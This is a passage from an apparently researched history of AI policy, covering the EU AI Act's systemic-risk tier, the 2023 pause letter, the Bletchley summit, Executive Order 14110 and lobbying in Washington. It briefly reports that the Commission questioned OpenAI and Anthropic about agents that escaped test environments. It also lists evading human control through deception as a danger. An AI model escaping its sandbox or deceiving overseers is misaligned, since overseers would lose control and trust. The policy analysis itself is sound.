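The growth of a domestic industry explains France's change of position at least as well. When France proposed duties in 2022, it had no major developer of language models. The Paris company Mistral AI started in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised the company, wrote that Parliament's text would effectively ban European language models. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha. American companies welcomed the three governments' position, even though the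 governments hoped to reduce Europe's dependence on them.

These governments had far more leverage than any lobbyist because they had votes in the Council and could have helped block the law, but they got only part of what they wanted. The deal reached in December 2023 kept binding duties but let companies demonstrate compliance through a code of practice, and it exempted many open-source models from some paperwork. The governments' intervention probably influenced those concessions, but it did not produce the special tier, which negotiators had already discussed.

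The evidence that the Future of Life Institute influenced the law is weaker. The institute had access, at least through the public consultation, and the final law covers the models it wanted covered. But France and the Parliament's lead negotiators also wanted them covered. So did Timnit Gebru and about 50 other specialists, who published a brief in April 2023 citing present harms and the power of large companies. ChatGPT made the subject hard to avoid, so lawmakers might well have acted without the institute.

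### The systemic risk tier

The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate the total with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, so the developer must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

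Regulators can check this number before anyone has used the model, which suits a technology with no fixed purpose. But it is a crude guide to danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. By outside estimates, the model behind the original ChatGPT would have fallen below the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below it, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is harmless.

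The code of practice, published in July 2025, spelled out "systemic risk" in terms close to the safety and security framings. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An earlier draft had also listed large-scale illegal discrimination, but the final code only requires companies to consider whether a model creates a systemic risk to fundamental rights.

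Companies lobbied over the code as well. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government also wrote to the Commission to object. Meta refused to sign the final code, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) compared the code with the Act and the 2019 guidelines and concluded that large technology companies had become co-producers of the rules that bind them. The study used the published texts, which are better evidence of how the code divides responsibility than of who changed its wording.

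### Rights rules wait while model rules take effect

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The rules for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products from 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

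The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the wider package follows company lobbying "article by article", in an analysis summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026). Similar wording would be evidence that the package drew on that lobbying. But the delay, at least, has other explanations. The technical standards were late, and national leaders had been demanding lighter regulation since 2024 for the sake of competitiveness, the central concern of the innovation framing.

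The same law added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which took effect this month, followed a scandal over users making such images with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Legislators could act within months because they could add the ban to an existing list of prohibited practices.

The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's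 first requests for information*). The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped from test environments, and reportedly plans formal investigations.

The EU is therefore enforcing its rules on the largest models at least 16 months before most of its rules on discrimination. National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are also behind schedule. Only eight of the 27 member states had named their contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai. Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, but only from December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is still collecting comments on the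 assessment form.

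## How extinction risk reached governments in 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that promised a "pro-innovation" approach and no new law. Seven months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted ministers from around the world to discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The change fits John Kingdon's account of policy windows fairly well, because within about half a year the public became alarmed, specialists published a detailed proposal, and leaders in London and Washington found political reasons to act.

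### The call for a pause

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by January more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly.

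More than 30,000 people eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The best known were Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and others, according to *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Since nobody could measure a model's power directly, the staff suggested limiting the amount of computation used in training. They also wanted longer-lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, audits and liability for harm.

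The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as evidence of AI's risks. This angered the people who had written *Stochastic Parrots*. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also thought the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and Reuters noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor.

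Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major then published a joint reply. They argued that the harm came from people and companies deploying automated systems, not from imaginary "digital minds". They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and stop exploiting workers. They also disputed the letter's account of laboratories caught in a race to build minds that nobody could control, arguing that companies were making choices for which they should be held accountable.

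The institute replied that people could work on both kinds of harm, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. The institute's demands for audits and liability support this defence, since a campaigner for the ethics framing could have made them too. But the letter did not mention discrimination, and the pause would have left every existing system in use.

### Hinton and the statement on extinction

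On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer believed this. Critics could accuse company heads of trying to attract investors by exaggerating their products' power, but that accusation was harder to make against Hinton, who was 75 and had just given up his job.

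Four weeks later, Hinton was among the first names on a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The statement, quoted in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did Bengio and Russell, but Meta's leaders did not. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the first day.

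None of those three chief executives had signed the pause letter, and the difference in wording probably explains why. The new sentence was only part of a frame by Robert Entman's test, because it defined a problem and ranked its importance but did not identify a cause, a responsible party or a remedy. People who wanted to stop the laboratories and people who ran them could therefore both sign it.

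### A plan for regulating frontier AI

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out how governments might supervise the most advanced models. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of Cohere, another AI developer. Others came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and Allan Dafoe's former centre, by then called the Centre for the Governance of AI. The authors did not all endorse every claim.

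They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Their examples were helping a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, producing personalised disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. They gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might not suffice:

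- **Unexpected capabilities.** Developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, and may miss an ability when they test it.
- **Unsafe deployment.** Users find ways around a model's safeguards, and developers cannot fully control how it behaves.
- **Proliferation.** Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but using one is cheap. After Meta gave selected researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted it online within about a week.

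The authors therefore wanted supervision to begin before release. Under the strictest version of their plan, a new model would go through the following stages:

1. Before training, the developer assesses the risks. It may need a licence, for which it has to show that it can protect the model from theft.
2. During and just after training, the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people can control the model. Outside experts run tests of their own.
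3. The results determine the release. A chatbot that answers school biology questions can go out freely. The developer should withhold, and perhaps delete, an assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture.
4. After release, the developer repeats a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months, and restricts the model if new dangers appear.

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" said that licensing present-day systems might be excessive, and that only strong evidence of large-scale danger would justify it. It also warned that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that regulators who depended on those companies for expertise might end up serving them. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher thanked in the paper for his comments, published a rebuttal within days. He argued that the paper's proposals would give a few companies and governments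 control of a technology that people would be safer sharing widely.

The authors disagreed about who the rules should cover. Some preferred to cover any attempt to extend general capabilities, since a regulator cannot know in advance which models will be dangerous. One practical option was to set a threshold for the computation used in training. The authors gave 10²⁶ operations as an example and estimated that the computing alone would cost about $100 million or more. Such a threshold would exempt universities and small companies.

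### Why London and Washington acted

Sunak wanted a role for Britain outside the EU. In May he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, and the official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". In June he announced a summit and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Britain had a plausible claim, since Google DeepMind was based in London and people in Oxford had been working on these risks for almost 20 years.

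President Joe Biden faced a divided Congress. Senators had held hearings, and Altman had suggested licences at one of them, but a law was still a long way off. The White House instead sought promises from companies, which it could get without a vote but could not enforce. On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to have their models tested by their own staff and by outsiders before release, guard the models against theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They also promised research on bias and privacy.

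Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address in September, and Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October. Sunak added that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He accepted the safety framing's warning but rejected its more forceful remedies.

### How the term "frontier AI" spread

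*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used the term "frontier" models in May, before the July paper did. Five days after the White House promises, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started a joint body, announced in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the body as possibly the first true AI lobby.

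| Date in 2023 | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| May | *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* | Models near or above the best existing ones, and different in scale, design or behaviour |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | Highly capable models that could severely threaten public safety |
| 21 July | White House commitments | Shared standards for "frontier AI safety" |
| 26 July | OpenAI and partners | Models that exceed the most advanced existing ones and can do many tasks |
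| September | British government | The Foundation Model Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 30 October | US Executive Order 14110 | "Dual-use foundation model" |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | "Frontier AI", in a text that 28 countries and the EU approved |

When the Forum began, the Futurum Group's analyst note *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* pointed out that "frontier models" was not yet a widely accepted term. Three months later, diplomats from China, Kenya and Brazil agreed to it. This is strong evidence that the term had caught on, but it doesn't show who was responsible. Researchers, companies and officials were all using it in July, and some of them worked together.

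The American order avoided the term but provides better evidence of the July paper's influence. Its definition lists three of the paper's four dangers, omitting disinformation. The third is evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which closely matches the paper's "deception and obfuscation". Both texts also use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Two groups could independently choose the same round number, but they are much less likely to independently choose such similar wording about deception. Either officials borrowed the language or both texts drew on the same source.

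The meaning of "frontier" changed as the term spread, and because the companies in the Frontier Model Forum left danger out of their definition, it came to mean technical leadership. Every version still covered only a handful of developers. Court risk scores and simple programs for sorting job applicants were always excluded, no matter how many people were treated unfairly as a result of their use.

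### The Bletchley summit

The British government held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* says the purpose was to find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that British officials chose this narrow subject because other international bodies already covered most of AI policy. They also invited countries that those bodies tended to leave out, including China, Indonesia, Nigeria and Rwanda.

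Delegates discussed misuse, unexpected capabilities, loss of control, and the effects of AI as it spreads through society, including bias, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth. China's presence also affected the agenda. CSIS observed that talk of cyberattacks seemed limited to criminals and other non-state groups, though officials in Washington worried at least as much about Chinese spying. Despite the alarm in the May statement, participants considered current systems "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk.

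In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said that its developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and also named fairness, privacy and human rights as matters to address. The declaration did not mention extinction and created no legal duties.

Executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI attended the summit, but most of the civil society groups in London for it were not invited and met at the British Library. The government invited a few critics, including the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of technology companies. More than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained to Sunak that he had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

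US Vice President Kamala Harris took up their complaint in a speech at the American embassy on the first day. She gave the example of an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She kept the word "safety" but tried to widen it to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

### Two safety institutes

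Sunak's government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, to which it had given £100 million, into the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models and do research. It also asked Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science, as ministers told the UK Parliament. The same week, the Biden administration announced an American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Congress allotted the American institute up to $10 million the following March.

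On the summit's second day, the leading companies agreed that governments could test their new models before and after release. China was not part of this agreement. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model or delay a launch. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of the major laboratories, only Google DeepMind had given the British institute any access before release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

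### Executive Order 14110

Two days before the summit, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which combined all five framings. It contains eight principles and instructions to dozens of agencies.

| Framing | Examples from the order |
|---|---|
| Safety | Testing guidelines from NIST; developers report test results to the government |
| Security | Developers report how they protect models from theft; the Commerce Department proposes rules for reporting foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services |
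| Ethics | Minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights; guidance on bias in hiring and housing |
| Governance | A chief AI officer in each agency; a council to coordinate them |
| Innovation | Shared computing for researchers; faster visas; at least four new research institutes |

The reporting rule was the order's main binding duty on developers. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. By outside estimates GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵, so the general threshold was set for the next generation. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Such a cluster, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold in

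10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a month is more realistic.

Biden based the rule on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. As with the chip controls of 2022, the government could act quickly because a security law already existed. Developers had to report the results of any tests on biological weapons, software flaws, the manipulation of events and a model's ability to copy itself. But until NIST issued guidance, they could choose whether to run these tests, and a bad result did not stop a release.

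### Which remedies gained ground

Testing, compute thresholds and government institutes went from proposals to policy within months. Officials could introduce them without new legislation, and the companies had already accepted testing in principle. In December, EU negotiators agreed on a compute threshold one-tenth of the American one.

No major laboratory paused. Musk, who had signed the March letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The proposed pause depended on competitors stopping together or on governments forcing them to stop, and no government was prepared to do so. A pause would also have conflicted with Sunak's and Biden's hopes that AI would benefit the economy.

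Licensing failed for different reasons. It needed legislation, its own advocates thought it premature for existing models, and opponents could argue that it would protect the largest companies from competition. The idea has not recovered in federal policy. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's own order of June 2026 uses the term "covered frontier models" but asks developers only for a voluntary review.

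Governments would very likely have acted on AI in 2023 even without the letters, because ChatGPT had made the subject unavoidable. The letters more likely influenced which risks governments focused on. Without them, officials might have concentrated on copyright, fraud or classroom cheating, the problems ChatGPT was causing. Instead, they created institutes to test for weapons and loss of control, two dangers the safety field had described for years.

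### What critics thought was lost

Soon after the summit, Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, argued that the word "safety" would narrow the choice of remedies even if politicians stretched it to cover present harms. Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, expected officials to respond with standards, audits and reporting rules, but to leave alone the constant surveillance and the loss of workers' power that, in his view, make AI profitable. He compared this with the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless" violence, which, according to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, led to better-run police forces and helped justify the growth of prisons.

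The comparison is a warning, not evidence about AI policy, and Chen acknowledged that Biden's order dealt with housing, work and education. Other parts of the order also count against the claim of neglect. Its section on safety and security takes up about eight pages of the Federal Register, roughly the same as the sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy combined. Biden endorsed collective bargaining over AI and told agencies to plan for appeals to a human when an automated system denies someone benefits.

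The order often uses weaker verbs in these sections, however. On competition, it "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its existing powers. On labour, it asked for reports and a set of best practices that employers did not have to follow. On privacy, it dealt mainly with the government's own data and with research. This was partly because a president has limited legal power to direct an independent commission and cannot create new privacy rights without Congress. For labour, Biden had no law comparable to the one he used to demand reports from developers.

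The critics' strongest evidence is therefore that the order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, while the new safeguards against discrimination applied mainly to federal agencies. But those safeguards were more demanding than the reporting rule. Under White House guidance from March 2024, an agency had to stop using an AI system that affected people's rights if it could not meet the minimum standards in time, unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. Developers faced no comparable requirement to withdraw a dangerous model.

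## Who paid for and supplied policy advice in Washington, 2023 to 2025

While Biden's officials were drafting the executive order, senators were trying to write AI laws with very few technical staff. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technology, in 1995, and money for permanent staff had since become tighter. Outside organisations filled part of the gap with fellows, who typically work in a congressional office for a year or two while someone else pays them. A 1970 law lets non-profits supply staff in this way.

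### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, which had funded much of the early AI safety field, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had written with Allan Dafoe about structural risks.

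Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also gave the think tank RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 to study AI and biosecurity, and had given CSET $97 million since 2019.

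Critics told Politico that this network was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing and towards long-term risks. Deborah Raji, who had retested the face products with Joy Buolamwini, expected this to lead to unsuitable policies. She thought licences would entrench the few companies able to meet the conditions, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. It had made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board.

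Zwetsloot replied that the programme did not pursue a particular policy, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 weakens the denial about screening. In it, the funder said it was open to applicants who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Fortune (2023) went further than the evidence by calling the influence covert, since Politico had found several of the placements on Horizon's own website, though the funding behind them was harder for an outsider to see.

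Politico's reporting is strong evidence that the fellows had access, but much weaker evidence of what they did with it. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

### Where the licensing proposal came from

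There is better evidence that people in this network promoted licences directly. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the document was unfinished and that funders did not influence its recommendations.

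By September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had included licences in their framework for AI legislation. This does not show whose advice they took. Sam Altman had recommended licences to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May. Congress never passed the framework.

Levine disputed that licences would help the largest companies, arguing that rules for frontier models would impose costs on OpenAI and Anthropic that smaller developers would escape. He and Raji were describing different competitors. A start-up with a modest model would gain an advantage over a licensed rival, but one that wanted to train a frontier model would have to meet the same requirements as OpenAI with far less money and staff.

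In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI legislation. Most prominently, they called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. They did not propose licences, but they asked committees to work out when testing before release should be compulsory. If the Horizon fellows had been as influential as their critics feared, their employers would probably have asked for more than this.

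### Company money in the same offices

Technology companies also helped pay for congressional fellows. Bordelon's December 2023 Politico article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported on six AI specialists whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the funding for them.

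| | Horizon | AAAS AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Number | More than a dozen | Six |
| Main funding | Open Philanthropy, with nearly $3 million set aside in 2022 | Foundations, non-profits and individuals (about 65%); five technology companies (about 35%) |
| Senate offices | Heinrich, Rounds, Young, Blumenthal; Commerce Committee | Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly; Banking Committee |
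| Who chose the fellows | Horizon | AAAS |

The idea for the AAAS fellowship came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, then wrote to friends who ran technology companies asking for money. AAAS moved quickly. Wagstaff, who worked for Kelly, was interviewed on 15 August, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August (Wagstaff 2026). Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and the association said that companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked.

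The two networks overlapped. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 towards the programme. Of the six fellows Wagstaff lists, two had worked for Google, Microsoft or Meta, and another came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dafoe's former centre. Heinrich and Rounds had fellows from both programmes, so a change in either senator's position would be hard to trace to one set of funders.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to both programmes because fellows might work on laws that affected their funders. Travis Moore thought having no experts at all was more dangerous. As a congressional aide, he once had so little help on a technology bill that he took his questions to a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress, a fellowship that now refuses corporate money. Moore argued that technically trained staff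 are better at resisting lobbyists. Two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but fewer than a third could.

Companies also pay for congressional staff to visit them. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) uses travel disclosures to describe sponsored trips in August 2025 that included Google, Meta and Palantir. According to Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026), a group whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has taken senior aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. The practice has continued. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a technology industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.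 All of this is evidence of access, but the disclosures do not show whether any aide changed a draft afterwards.

### What senators heard in public

Blumenthal's subcommittee held six hearings on "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) went through about 15 hours of recordings, grouped statements by theme, and found three recurring ideas.

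The first idea was that AI would bring vast benefits. Altman hoped that future systems would help cure cancer and address climate change, but admitted that current ones could not. Blumenthal later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. Witnesses and senators also voiced a second idea, that AI was inevitable. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause, and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values, and that they must stay ahead of China.

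Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators took them up. However, Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in one place, but writes in another that 21 people testified. The paper's appendix lists 21 names, each with a label.

| Label in Leach's appendix | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 |
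| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no technology label | 4 |
| News and broadcasting | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Current industry representatives were therefore the largest group but well short of a majority. Thirteen of the 21 had a past or present tie to the industry, but they included Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, neither of whom was there to speak for a technology company.

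The order of the hearings also weakens the claim that senators took these ideas from companies, since they may have already held some of them. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September. Senator Chris Coons also raised the contest with Chinese values at the first hearing.

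Leach had to interpret the statements, and another reader might group some of them differently. The paper presents Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion as praise for the technology. But Russell, who had signed the pause letter, called this value "a huge magnet" pulling people forward, which could equally be a warning that they would be hard to stop.

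Witnesses who shared these ideas still disagreed about remedies. Altman wanted licences for the most capable models, while IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses rather than the technology itself. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, asked for bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing, and news executives wanted AI companies to pay for the articles they used in training. Blumenthal's belief that AI development was inevitable helped him dismiss a pause, but he still proposed licences. The hearings are good evidence that witnesses had access to lawmakers, but the phrases they shared are only weak evidence that lawmakers adopted the witnesses' ideas.

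### How companies try to set the agenda

Most lobbying takes place in private, so researchers have had to ask people who see it. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and policy specialists about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a company has not captured officials if it persuades them to adopt a good rule, or if it lobbies for a bad one and fails.

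The researchers showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards certain problems, or offer their own safety policies as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
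| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and publicise favourable examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives as the people who understand the technology |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence policymakers indirectly, through the press |

Agenda-setting is closest to what this history calls framing. Interviewees described companies telling officials that regulation would hand victory to China, or that safety and innovation were opposites. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to steer arguments toward technical details, on which they had more data than anyone else. The same person thought technical staff sometimes made a congressional office less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. If so, the fellowships could have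 moderated policy even if no funder told anyone to do so.

These numbers count the interviews in which a channel was raised as important and don't measure how well it worked. The researchers asked about companies and did not interview anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so their results cannot be used to compare Open Philanthropy's influence with Microsoft's. Wei and colleagues also report that most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Two years later, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reached a much harsher conclusion, calling the companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

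### Safety research as an argument against safety law

A company does not have to reject the safety framing to oppose regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how it can use the framing to keep rules voluntary:

1. The company promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. It presents the tests as rigorous, so that officials will trust the promise.
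2. A legislature proposes binding rules. The company answers that the science of testing is too young to write into law.
3. Governments and companies pay for more research on testing. This makes the tests more authoritative, while the decision to act on them stays with the company.

Their evidence comes largely from the companies' own statements. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that risk evaluation was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected to parts of SB 1047, a Californian bill on advanced models, and called the immaturity of risk evaluation "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". When Anthropic introduced its safety policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of its model Claude.

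The two claims about testing conflict less than they seem to, because a test may be good enough to make a company cautious but too unreliable to decide whether the company has broken the law. Yew and Judge want officials to ask how else a safety measure benefits the company that adopts it. They do not say that the safety methods fail or that the companies are insincere. Their quotations show what companies requested, but not that any American rule would have been stronger without those requests.

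Both researchers worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy helped launch with a 2016 grant. At least in this case, the funder's money supported people who criticised how companies used safety research.

### What companies put in writing

When a federal agency plans a rule or asks for information, anyone can send written comments, which the agency usually publishes. If companies win arguments by overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should contain a lot of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this using comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They started with 13,698 comments, removed short ones, duplicates and unreadable files, and counted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

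Businesses cited fewer sources than any group except private individuals. The statistical model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length, compared with more than nine in one from a civil society group or university. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference. Of all self-citations, 55% came from 38 commenters, ten of which were businesses.

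Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information. A company that can explain its position to officials informally may have less need to cite sources in its comments. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so some companies may leave the detailed argument to them.

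The study measures what commenters supplied, which is a form of access. It does not measure their effect on policy, since many of the proposals never became rules. Even an agency's citation of a comment would be poor evidence of influence. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules on all subjects, which Tran and colleagues cite, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments accompanied no change to the binding text.

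### Did companies want these rules?

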